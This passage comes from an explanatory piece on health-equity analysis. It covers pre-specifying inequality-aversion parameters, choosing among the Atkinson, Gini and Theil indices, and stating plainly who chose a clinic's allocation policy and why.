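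Advance plans have limits. Someone with experience of similar programmes may guess that a low ε will favour policies like A. A developer could also explore the data privately before writing the plan, though this is harder if the authority keeps the dated plan and releases the data only afterwards. A plan can also prove unsuitable, for instance if ε is 1 or more and some patients unexpectedly get nothing. The authority should then change the plan but report the results under both versions. NICE similarly lets companies depart from its preferred DCEA methods if they justify the change and support it with evidence.

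### Keeping the report short and the decision clear

Many readers will find a page of measures harder to understand than a single Gini. For example, the table of 11 measures for the screening programme lists a Gini of 0.03111 for the targeted reminder and 0.03113 for the universal one, and few people could say what that difference means. The clinic can explain the main point to patients without an index, by saying that it chose the policy that gives the worst-off neighbourhood 8 units instead of 4, and that this choice reduces the total from 70 to 50. Readers who want to check the decision can read the full report.

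The full report doesn't need every index either. *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* uses the Atkinson index as its main measure and the Gini and Theil indices as checks. It notes that the Theil and Atkinson indices have been highly correlated in past applications, so agreement between them adds little information. A check is most useful when it reflects a different value judgement from the main measure. For the clinic, total benefit and maximin are more informative checks than three more members of the Atkinson family.

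Developers might also use the table to avoid defending a choice, by publishing results for every ε and leaving readers to pick one. But the scheduler can follow only one policy, and somebody has chosen it. The report should therefore name the policy and whoever is responsible for the choice, and explain why they rejected the main alternative. The health authority would have to defend giving up 20 units of care so that the worst-off neighbourhood gets 4 more. It should also state what evidence would change its decision, such as a medical finding that 4 units are enough for safe treatment.
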